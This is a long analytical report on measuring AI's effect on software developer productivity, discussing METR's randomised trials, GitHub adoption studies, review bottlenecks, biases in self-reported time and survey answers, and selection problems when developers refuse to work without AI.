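Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. The projects in which METR found a slowdown were ten years old on average.

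### From lines of code to releases

After a pull request is merged, further steps remain before anyone uses the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these later stages. This study is also observational. The researchers matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it without leaving a public trace. The table gives the average increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

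| Measure | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work unattended added commits equal to another 34% of developers' previous output. Adding the effects of the three kinds of tool gives the study's headline figures of about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These totals combine results from developers who adopted code completion in 2022 and others who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group showed the whole increase.

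The percentage gains in coding activity are also somewhat too high to apply directly to a company. Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's own percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as a 200% gain. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter, compared with the 109% average. People also tend to pick up new tools when they are about to be busy, which could inflate the estimates. To see by how much, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a software-packaging tool that involves no AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if busy spells caused that whole rise, an effect of that size would account for only a small part of the increase with agents.

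Verbose code surely explains some of the drop from 741% more lines to 20% more releases, since it adds lines without adding releases. If developers also split their work into smaller pull requests, part of the drop from 65% to 20% would be due to inflated counts too. Lines per commit did not fall after adoption, which is some evidence against splitting, although longer code could have hidden the splitting.

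Counting releases also has a flaw, because a project on a fixed monthly schedule makes twelve releases a year however much goes into each one. The 20% figure could therefore understate what reached users. But Demirer and colleagues prefer the explanation that people at the later stages could not keep up, which fits Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews slowed after coding agents arrived.

The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of those apps with fewer than ten ratings went from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or users may have no more time and attention to give. The analysis covers only new apps, so it leaves out both improvements to existing apps and the software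 that companies build for their own use.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Large gains in coding can produce small gains in delivery even if every line is useful. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time between opening an issue and releasing the fix, and design, review and testing take the other 70%. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the new total is

0.70 + 0.30/2 = 0.85

If coding takes 30% of the time needed to produce a piece of software and AI halves it, the work takes 15% less time and throughput rises by about 18% (1/0.85 ≈ 1.18). Even if coding were instant, the other 70% of the time would remain, so throughput could rise by at most 43%. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

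The calculation suits a developer who does every stage alone and can spend the time saved on the next task. A team with separate reviewers may gain less. Suppose eight people each write one change a day and two others can each review four, so the team merges eight changes a day. If AI doubles the writers' speed, they produce 16 changes a day, but the reviewers still approve only eight, and the review queue grows by eight a day. The number of pull requests submitted each day would double while the number merged stayed the same.

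Real stages fall between these cases, because good code can partly make up for a shortage of review. Demirer and colleagues built a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At one or above, increasing either input alone could raise output without limit.

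The researchers' results for code completion fit an elasticity of about 0.25. A second parameter, the weight on the previous stage's output, came out at about 0.75. With human effort held fixed, those values limit how much an endless supply of input can raise the output of the next stage:

(1 − 0.75)^(0.25/(0.25 − 1)) = 1.59

So the next stage can produce at most 59% more, however much code AI writes. The developers using agents exceeded this limit, with 187% more files changed. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents doing some of the work at later stages as well as supplying more code. They describe the model as highly stylised, so the 59% is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

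### Moving people to the slow stage

Firms can also raise output by reorganising, which the calculations above leave out. In the ten-person team, moving one writer to review leaves seven people writing 14 changes a day and three reviewing up to 12. Output rises from eight to 12, a gain of 50% with no improvement in the AI. Faster review would also help the developer who works alone. If review takes another 30% of the original time and its speed doubles too, total time falls to 70% of the original and throughput rises by 43% instead of 18%.

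In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends changes of this kind, including smaller teams, which need less coordination, and more people assigned to merging, releasing and maintaining software. AI may also take over more of the late stages, which would narrow the gap between code and releases.

The company that ordered a doubling has already tried something similar, though it relied more on automated review than on moving people. Its volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

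Even with this relief, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than others of similar size by the same author. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers rather than by speeding up their reviews.

It is hard to tell so far whether that trade-off was worthwhile. The share of changes that were reversed stayed steady, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely. But a team reverses a change only after somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is easier than repairing it, so code that nobody quite understands would not show up in that figure for a long time. The company's experience is good evidence that a firm can ease a review bottleneck within a year, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without serious drawbacks.

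### One word for 187 measures

Researchers have used hours per task, lines of code, commits, pull requests and releases as measures of productivity. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants published since 2023 and catalogued 187 measures of productivity or closely related outcomes. A typical study used five. Even the time to complete a task had no standard definition. Some researchers timed it directly, while others asked developers to estimate the percentage of time saved or rate their speed on a scale.

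With so little overlap, the reviewers judged that they could not combine the results into a single average effect, so they sorted the findings by direction instead. Most were positive, but neutral and negative results were considerably more common among objective measurements and statistical tests than among developers' own opinions of how much AI had helped.

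## Errors in what workers report about their own productivity

Developers may report larger benefits from AI tools than measurements show, either because they are mistaken or because they are reporting something other than what was measured. Someone who has just fixed a bug with AI could report that the fix took 50 minutes, that it would have taken two hours without AI, or that AI doubled the value of their work that month. Surveys often treat all three as reports of productivity, although each is prone to different errors.

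Suppose a developer logs 50 minutes fixing a bug with AI, estimates that the fix would have taken two hours without it, and makes a claim about the value of the work. A screen recording could confirm the 50 minutes. The two hours is a counterfactual self-report, which nobody can confirm directly because the bug is already fixed. The claim about value is a judgement that also depends on what else the developer might have done that month and how much anyone needed the work.

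### Random, systematic and differential error

In METR's early-2025 trial, work that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. The harm from errors in workers' reports depends more on the pattern of the errors than on their size.

Random error makes some reported times too high and others too low. For example, a developer might log 90 minutes for one 100-minute task and 110 for the next. These errors cancel out over many tasks, so the estimated slowdown is still 19% on average, but detecting it takes more data. If the errors have the same variance as the true times, the trial needs twice as many tasks.

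Systematic error pushes every report in the same direction. Mathiowetz, Brown and Bound's *Measurement Error in Surveys of the Low-Income Population* describes a large US government survey in which answers to a single question about family income understated annual income by about 20%. If tasks took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, developers who under-reported all their times by 20% would log 80 and 95.2 minutes, and the difference would still be 19%.

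Differential error is larger or smaller with AI than without it. If developers log all of their time without AI but only 80% of their time with it, the records show 100 minutes and 95.2 minutes, and AI appears to make them about 5% faster. In general,

reported ratio = true ratio × (share of AI time reported ÷ share of non-AI time reported)

If workers left out 16% of the time they spent on tasks done with AI, their reports would completely hide a 19% slowdown, and leaving out a third would make it look like a 20% saving. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because it arises after assignment, when workers know which condition they are in.

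Reporting errors can differ between treatment and control groups even when people report concrete facts. In a field experiment in Kenya, Deutschmann and Tjernström compared farmers' reports of how much land they cultivated with GPS measurements. On average, farmers in the treatment group misreported by less than those in the control group.

### What employers' records show about survey answers

Economists have usually assumed that reporting errors are "classical", meaning unrelated to the true value or to anything else in the analysis. *Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001) reviewed validation studies, which compare people's answers with accurate records. These studies quite often found that errors were negatively correlated with the true value: people with high values tended to understate them, and people with low values tended to overstate them.

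For *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (1989), Bound, Brown and colleagues interviewed 418 workers at a large manufacturing company and checked their answers against its records. The workers reported their annual earnings fairly accurately but their annual hours less so. Hourly pay calculated from the two answers was much less reliable, and asking about "usual" pay and hours made it even less reliable. The workers mentioned barely a third of the spells of unemployment in the company's records. People who forget being out of work could also forget time spent correcting an AI's mistakes.

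*Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* models one reason why errors would be negatively correlated with the true value. People who know they don't remember exactly may give their best guess. A developer who can't recall how long each task took might put down two hours for most of them, which understates the long tasks and overstates the short ones.

Bound and colleagues estimated that this kind of guessing could make the effects of other factors on earnings look 10 to 17% smaller than they are. The same compression would reduce METR's 19% slowdown to about 16 or 17%, but it couldn't turn a slowdown into a speedup. The risk of a misleading result is greater if the guesses also depend on beliefs about AI. A developer who assumes that AI saves time will guess shorter times for tasks done with it, so the error will differ between tasks done with AI and tasks done without it.

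### Checking the times that METR's developers logged

The developers in METR's trial logged their own working time, so the trial's main outcome was self-reported. METR asked them to count only active time, so two and a half hours of work spread over a week counted as two and a half hours, and days spent waiting for a reviewer didn't count. In McKenzie's *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, an interview with the trial's first author, the host incorrectly refers to the start and stop times as automatically recorded.

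The best check on these logs is the screen recordings, from which Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the logs for the same tasks. Dividing 1.24 by 1.25 gives 0.99, so developers under-reported their time with AI by only about 1% more than their time without it. For misreporting alone to explain the study's overall slowdown of 19%, they would have had to over-report their time with AI by about 19% relative to their time without it. The check is imperfect because developers chose when to record and often didn't record small changes after review. Still, it makes it unlikely that the slowdown came from developers logging their time less accurately in one condition than in the other.

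About 12% of the tasks had not been through review when the study ended, so their revision times were missing. Becker and colleagues filled in the average revision time from the same condition. They also tested two extremes, assuming an hour of revisions for every such task in one condition and none in the other, then the reverse. They still found slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

Logs may be less reliable now that developers use agents. Some participants in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, said they found it hard to report their time because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work on task A, and 40 minutes on task B while the agent runs. If the developer logs an hour for A and 40 minutes for B, an hour of work becomes 100 minutes in the data. Another developer might forget the many short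 checks on the agent and log too little. Both errors arise mostly on tasks with AI, so they are differential. The close match between logs and recordings in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence that logs kept today are accurate.

### The gap between perceived and measured speedup

The developers logged their time well but were very wrong about how AI affected it. Their forecasts before the coin tosses implied that AI would reduce the time by 24%. After the study, METR asked each developer for one number describing how AI had affected their speed across all the tasks, where 2 meant twice as fast, 1 meant no difference and 0.5 meant half as fast. Their answers implied that AI had reduced the time by 20%, but the measured effect was a 19% increase.

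The developers believed that tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI as without it. The true figure was about 1.19, so their estimate was too low by a factor of about 1.5.

Developers could keep careful logs for weeks without noticing the slowdown because one person's logs contain very little information about the average effect of AI. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, and the forecast times had a standard deviation of more than an hour. If the actual times varied as much, the difference between one developer's average times with and without AI would have a standard error of about 36 minutes, which is larger than the slowdown of about 20 minutes per task. Even a developer who analysed their own logs could easily have missed the slowdown, so they had little evidence to correct their initial belief.

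The trial shows that developers' beliefs about their own productivity can be badly wrong, but it is weak evidence of how wrong they usually are. It had 16 participants, and METR knows of no other study that has collected both survey and experimental estimates from the same developers on the same measure. Becker told McKenzie that the experiment was too small to conclude that people are systematically too optimistic, and preferred to call their reports "unreliable".

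### Liking a tool and saving time with it

Two studies at large companies show that different kinds of favourable answer can differ widely. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) ran a three-week trial of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, surveying developers before and after and asking them to fill in a short diary each day. They also collected telemetry, automatic records of developers' activity, from six weeks before the trial until its end. They compared 35 developers who received Copilot for the first time with 29 who agreed to go without, and followed 42 existing users separately.

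The new users' average agreement with the statement "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and their agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly. One participant wrote in the diary that Copilot's suggestions had made them 50% more productive. But none of the six telemetry measures, which included pull requests, code changes and time spent in the coding environment, changed significantly.

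The trial was too small to show that this is another case of developers imagining a benefit, and its telemetry is consistent with no effect, a useful gain or a loss. Microsoft's main Copilot trial had 1,521 developers and only just detected a 27% increase in pull requests, partly because uptake was low. Butler and colleagues suggest that three weeks may have been too short, and many participants wrote that planning meetings, holidays or on-call duty had left them little time to code. Butler and colleagues also excluded the quarter of the treatment group who never used the tool and the quarter of the control group who tried some form of generative AI, which reduced the sample further and weakened the randomisation.

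The new users may also have been right that Copilot was useful in ways that telemetry doesn't record. Some used it instead of web searches, and others said even its wrong suggestions helped them think about a problem differently.

*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey responses from 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon who had access to Copilot. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was only 0.34. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied despite reporting savings of half an hour a week or less, and more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

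Most of these developers evidently weren't turning a general liking for the tool into a claim about speed. It's unclear whether they estimated their savings accurately, because Chen and colleagues couldn't get reliable telemetry to compare with the answers. The response options may also have influenced the answers, since they stopped at "2+ hours per week", which might suggest to a respondent that two hours is already a lot. Mathiowetz and colleagues list response options among the things that shape how people understand a question.

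### METR's survey of technical workers

Reported gains from newer tools are much larger. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

METR also asked respondents how much AI increased the value of their work, because people may use AI to do quick extra tasks that matter little. One version of the question asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement. A third asked what fraction of the value respondents could have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much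 value with AI as without.

The spread in the answers is a sign of error. METR designed the questions about months and fractions so that the answers would roughly match. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match one month's work with it should also say that, without AI, they could have produced about half the value in the same time. The answers differed enough to surprise METR, which suggests that many people don't have a settled estimate and work one out in response to the wording.

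METR's staff gave lower estimates of the value they gained from AI than any other group it examined. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and had adjusted their answers towards the truth. But they may have adjusted too far, or their work may benefit less from AI. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody measured what the staff produced with and without AI.

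METR looked more closely at seven people who gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents completing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two. These are the most extreme answers, so they are weak evidence of whether the median is too high.

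The sample also limits what the survey can show. METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. People with strong views on AI were probably more likely to take part. About 70% of respondents were paid, $200 on average. The payment may have drawn in some people with less interest in the subject, but it doesn't make the sample representative.

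Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable at that time. METR notes that this is close to what the developers in its trial expected then, which was a 24% reduction in time, or about 1.3 times the speed. But those developers turned out to be slower with AI, so the two groups may agree because they share the same mistaken impression.

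### Why people might overestimate the gain

Work with AI may feel faster because it takes less effort. One developer in METR's trial said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", and another admitted not really thinking about some of the problems. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that so many did so only because they misjudged their speed. But another developer noticed no difference in effort, so lower effort can't be the whole explanation.

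McKenzie suggests that "flow" may be a related cause. Programmers often describe being so absorbed in a problem that they don't notice hours passing. If AI changes how often this happens, it could also change how long the work seems to take. Nobody in the trial measured flow, and the developers' logs were accurate, which suggests that they could keep track of time when they had to.

People may also undercount the time they spend waiting for AI and checking its output. One developer in the trial browsed Twitter during these waits, while another claimed never to wait more than about 20 seconds. Waiting and checking together took up about 13% of the time on tasks with AI. If a developer forgot all of this, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would seem to have taken about 104, which is still longer than the 100 minutes it would have taken without AI. To believe that AI had saved 20%, the developer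 would also have to think the task would have taken about 130 minutes without it. Forgotten waiting and checking can therefore explain only part of the gap, and much of the error probably comes from overestimating how long the task would have taken without AI.

Workers may also overstate how much AI helps them because they want to please the researchers or seem up to date. Survey research shows that people over-report behaviour that others approve of, and in many companies people now take pride in using AI well. This probably wasn't the main reason developers in METR's trial overestimated the benefit of AI. The outside experts had a financial reason to forecast accurately and nothing to gain by flattering anyone, yet they predicted even larger time savings than the developers did, so the developers most likely believed what they reported.

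The simplest explanation for the developers' error is that they began with the common belief that AI saves time, had too little evidence of their own to overturn it, and could never see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Feeling that the work took less effort would then have helped to sustain the belief. This explanation fits the small change in their estimates of the time saved, from 24% before the study to 20% after it, but METR's data can't separate these causes.

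### What developers still know

The developers in METR's trial had a good idea of which tasks would be long, even though they were wrong about whether AI would shorten them. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

The developers also had some idea of where AI would help most. Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks by how large a speedup the developer had predicted. AI didn't slow the developers down on tasks where they had predicted saving a third or more of their time, and it slowed them most where they had expected the least help. The groups were small, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, a manager could reasonably use developers' judgement to decide which tasks to give to an AI, while ignoring their estimates of the average gain.

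Some of the apparent disagreement between surveys and experiments may also come from differences in the tools people were using. METR notes that, apart from its own trials, most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI systems could do much more on their own. A threefold speedup reported in 2026 therefore doesn't conflict with a slowdown measured in early 2025. Anyone who divides recent survey answers by the error found in the early 2025 trial assumes that people misjudge coding agents as much as they misjudged Cursor.

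Surveys are cheap and quick, and AI companies can run them on staff whose work outsiders will never see. They can also cover things that no activity record does, such as which jobs people no longer hand to a colleague. Answers deserve more weight the more they concern things the developer has directly observed.

### Diaries, activity records and AI judges

Asking workers sooner can make their reports more accurate. Time diaries rely less on memory, and METR has proposed combining time-use studies with carefully chosen survey questions. Mathiowetz and colleagues write that studies generally find more errors when people have to recall a longer period, but that several found no such effect. They add that the complexity of the events may matter more than the time elapsed, so a day spent switching between four agents could be hard to reconstruct even that evening.

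Participants also have to keep up their diaries. Those in Butler and colleagues' trial submitted an average of about eight over three weeks. Even a perfect diary would record only what happened, so the developer would still have to guess how the day would have gone without AI.

Researchers can get a more complete record from the software itself. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher analysed 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code by seven METR staff in January 2026. The method calculates

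time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

To measure the time spent, the researcher divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each one in which the person had typed a message to an agent. A window counted only once even if the person was using several agents, which avoids the double counting that makes hand-kept logs unreliable. But the method would miss 20 minutes spent reading the agent's code without typing a message.

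Another AI model, GPT-5, read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts without AI. The resulting speedup factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR treats each factor as a rough upper limit on that person's true speedup.

To test the judge, METR compared its estimates with 34 made by staff. They were typically within a factor of two or three of each other, and the judge's were usually higher. On several days METR also asked some of the staff how many times faster Claude Code had made them, and every answer was below the estimate from the transcripts. The staff's answers may have been closer to the truth, since the judge tended to count a task as successful if the user stopped without complaining. But the staff may also have answered cautiously because they worked at an organisation known for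 finding that developers overestimate their speedup.

The comparison doesn't show whether the judge or the staff were right, because both were estimating how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody had measured. A judge that agreed perfectly with the staff would have repeated any mistakes they shared. METR suggests checking the method against a randomised trial, which would provide measured times for work done without AI.

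Epoch AI similarly used AI judges to estimate how long the public work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, would have taken without AI. The judges estimated that on 8% of the days on which someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026, the work would have taken more than 24 hours unassisted, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer could do that much by hand in a day, so if the estimates are even roughly right, AI must have contributed a good deal on those days. Epoch AI warns that the estimates are only an upper bound on time saved, partly because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

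### Managers, repeated questions and real payments

METR suggests that AI companies prioritise surveying managers or productivity researchers over the workers who use the tools. A manager doesn't feel the reduced effort of working with an agent and can compare what several people deliver. But managers don't see how the same work would have gone without AI either, and one who argued for buying the tool may want to believe it works. METR hasn't yet tested whether their answers are more accurate than workers'.

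Asking the same question in several ways can catch careless answers. METR removed 10 of its original 359 respondents because their answers contradicted each other too often or described impossible working hours. But these checks can't find an error that affects every answer in the same way. For example, someone who mistakenly believes that AI has doubled their output will answer every version of the question consistently.

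METR also wants to survey the same people again. Its respondents expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027, and a later survey could show whether they then report such a gain, which would test how well people predict their own future opinions. It would also show the trend in AI's effect fairly well if each person's bias stayed about the same, but bias may change as the tools become more familiar or fashionable.

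Asking people to put a price on AI access could make them think harder about their answers. METR asked its respondents how much they would sacrifice to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. The question was hypothetical, and METR estimated the salaries with an AI model. Some answers exceeded the respondent's entire estimated pay, so METR considers the evidence weak. It proposes repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose access.

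Economists often measure how much a developer values AI by asking for the smallest payment they would accept to give it up for a month, then drawing a price at random. If the price is at least as high as the developer's figure, the developer receives that price and loses access. If it is lower, nothing changes. It is in the developer's interest to answer honestly, because too high a figure could mean missing a payment they would have been glad to take, and too low a figure could mean giving up AI for less than it is worth to them.

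If developers were asked how much they would need to be paid to give up an AI tool, even honest answers would measure how much they want the tool, not how much it raises output. A salaried developer whose output doubles may earn nothing extra, and so might ask for little. Another might demand a large sum to give up a tool that makes the day easier but no more productive. METR suggests asking employers for their price instead, and asking workers about other useful tools for comparison. An employer has more reason to care about output, but would still have to estimate how much AI changes it.

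A more direct remedy is to measure the error and correct for it. Nutrition researchers face a similar problem because people misreport what they eat. They sometimes collect self-reports from everyone in a trial and biological measurements from only some participants, then use the comparison to adjust the remaining self-reports. A company could likewise survey 1,000 developers and run a randomised trial with 60 of them, comparing the speedup those 60 believed they had with the speedup measured in the trial. In their 2001 review, Bound and colleagues recommended drawing this smaller group at random from the main survey instead of using a separate group of convenient volunteers. For AI tools, this would mean finding randomly chosen developers who are still willing to do some work without AI.

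## When developers will not work without AI

A randomised trial works only if its participants will accept whichever group they are assigned to. Medical researchers have long had trouble with patients who won't. *A novel preference-informed complementary trial (PICT) design for clinical trial research* describes how someone who badly wants a new treatment may refuse to join, or may join, be assigned the old treatment, and then drop out or switch. If people refuse before assignment, the two groups still match, but the result holds only for the kind of person who was willing to join. If more people leave one group than the other after assignment, the groups may no longer match.

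Developers who stay in a trial can also skew its result if they are disappointed with the group they are assigned to. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* gives the example of 100 people who join a trial comparing a drug with psychotherapy, 80 of whom want the drug. After an even draw, 80% of the drug group are pleased and 80% of the therapy group are disappointed. The paper uses this example to show that randomisation can't balance disappointment between the groups, because the draw itself causes it. Developers assigned to work without AI may likewise put in less effort, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

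### METR's second trial

METR ran into these problems when it repeated its early-2025 experiment with newer tools. The first trial had found a 19% slowdown. The second began in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported its results the following February. The new trial had 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new, with a median of ten years' experience. They earned $50 an hour and completed more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. As before, they described each task in advance, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it.

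When AI was allowed, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with a useful saving, no effect or a small slowdown.

METR believes that AI probably helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. One reason is the wide intervals. The comparison with the first trial is also inexact, because the 19% slowdown was measured across all 16 original developers, only ten of whom came back. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including some small, new ones. Earlier studies suggest that AI should help more on such projects, yet the new recruits' measured gain was smaller, which may be due to chance. The most serious problem is that nobody knows what the trial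 left out.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable but says more confidently that the new data suggest "material acceleration". The measured times alone don't support that conclusion. It also relies on what developers told METR, which is weak evidence, and on an argument that the missing developers and tasks would have shown larger gains.

### Which way each problem pushes the result

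A growing share of developers told METR that they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks of their own choosing. METR concludes that it is missing the developers who expect the most from AI. If those developers really do gain more, the measured speedup is too small, but they might just be more optimistic. In the first trial, AI did better on the tasks where developers expected the most from it, so expectations partly predict the gains, and METR is probably right that the measured speedup is too small.

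Between 30% and 50% of developers also said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR doesn't report how many tasks they withheld. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand, even though, at $50 an hour, doing one by hand would have paid $1,000 instead of $100.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time on 50 of them and makes no difference to the other 50. Doing everything with AI takes 25 + 50 = 75 hours, a saving of 25%. Now suppose the developer withholds 40% of the tasks that AI speeds up, which is 20 tasks. The trial covers the remaining 80, and the saving it shows is

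1 − (15 + 50)/80 = 19%

An error of six percentage points is modest, but its size depends on which tasks the developer withheld. If AI would have cut the time on those 20 tasks by 90%, doing everything with AI would take 67 hours and the true saving would be 33%. The true saving would also be 33% if the developer withheld a single 20-hour task that AI could finish in two hours. The trial shows 19% in all of these cases, and nobody could distinguish them by analysing the 80 submitted tasks.

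Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The results therefore understate AI's usefulness if the developers mostly gave up on long or tedious tasks, and overstate it if they mostly gave up on small ones they didn't care about.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and that lower pay contributed. Developers gave up less money by refusing at the lower rate, so the cut probably increased the bias from missing developers and tasks. Some of the difference between the two trials could also come from who was willing to work at each rate.

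METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It thinks the bias is limited, because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing from the trial. But the true speedup could still be lower than the estimate, which chance may have pushed up. The trial also probably missed the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for forecasting how agents will affect AI research.

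### Several agents at once

The bias is harder to predict when a developer runs several agents at once. More careful logging could avoid counting the same minutes twice, but random assignment by task would still disrupt the way these developers work.

Suppose a developer normally has agents working on four tasks at once. Each task needs 15 minutes of the developer's attention over an hour, so the developer completes four tasks an hour. Each task would take an hour by hand, so the true saving is 75% per task. In the trial, random assignment rules out AI for two of the four tasks. The two remaining agents need 30 minutes of attention in total. If the developer waits for them during the other 30 minutes and counts that as working time, each task with AI takes 30 minutes and the saving appears to be 50%.

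The developer could instead use the gaps to work on a task by hand. Interruptions from the agents would make that task take longer, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Both could happen on the same afternoon, so nobody can say in general whether the estimated benefit would be too high or too low.

### How much the effect varies between tasks and developers

Withholding tasks biases the result only if AI helps more on those tasks than on others. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026, a pseudonym) used METR's public data to estimate how much the effect varied. The estimated speedup was 6% overall. It was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. In a model that let the effect differ between developers, the average speedup was 7% and the largest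 for any one developer was 25%.

TFD then tried to adjust for the missing work by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. This gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup, and warns that the method can't truly correct for missing data.

The gap between 12% and 5% fits METR's view that selection hides some of the benefit. But TFD reported no margins of error and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger gap. The 20% figure is not an upper limit, because developers deliberately kept out jobs like the one that would have taken 20 hours by hand and two with AI. That would be a saving of 90%, far above the best individual result in the data.

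### Bounds for dropout

When people or tasks drop out of an experiment after random assignment, a standard approach in economics is to calculate the highest and lowest effects consistent with the data. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, David Lee (2008) developed one such method to study whether Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised hourly wages. A lottery had decided who could enrol, but only people with jobs had wages to compare, and the programme itself changed who had a job.

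Suppose a coding trial randomly assigns 100 tasks to each group, and developers finish 90 with AI and 72 without it. Assume that developers would finish with AI any task they would finish without it. The 90 finished tasks then include about 72 that developers would have finished either way and 18 that they finished only because they had AI. To compare the same kind of tasks in both groups, we need to remove those 18, but we don't know which ones they are.

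Lee's solution is to try both extremes. Suppose 18 of the 90 tasks done with AI took 30 minutes each, 54 took 80 and 18 took 180, for an average of 90 minutes, and the 72 tasks done without AI averaged 100 minutes.

| Tasks removed from the AI group | Average time with AI | Change in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 minutes | −10% |
| The 18 longest | 67.5 minutes | −32.5% |
| The 18 shortest | 105 minutes | +5% |

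Ignoring sampling error, the true effect on tasks that developers would finish either way lies between −32.5% and +5%. If the 18 extra tasks were mostly long, the effect is near −32.5%, but the method doesn't assume that they were.

The width of the range depends on how much completion rates differ between the groups, not on how much data is missing in total. In the Job Corps study, about 54% of people had no wage 90 weeks after random assignment, yet Lee's bounds put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%. After four years, the data still ruled out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. An older method that assumes nothing about who is missing gave a range of −75% to +80%.

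The bounds are less helpful when the groups differ a lot. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of getting people to work with AI, had to trim about 24% of the control group's results on one task and 29% on another. The estimate for the first task was −4.96 on the study's scale, and its whole range was negative, from −7.01 to −3.34. The estimate for the second task was +0.77, but its range ran from −1.58 to +1.90, so the direction of the effect was uncertain.

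The method also assumes that access to AI affects dropout in only one direction. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that this assumption is sometimes doubtful and proposes a weaker one. In a coding trial, a developer might give up on a task they would have finished by hand because an agent has made a mess of the code. If that happens often, the calculation removes the wrong number of tasks.

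Even if the assumption holds, Lee bounds can't fix the main problems in METR's second trial. They compare how many tasks developers finished in each group, so they miss tasks that developers never submitted. If every developer withheld the tasks AI would help with most and finished all the others, there would be nothing to trim, and the bounds would shrink to a single, misleading number. The bounds also exclude tasks that developers would finish only with AI, where the benefit may be greatest, and they can't correct badly logged hours.

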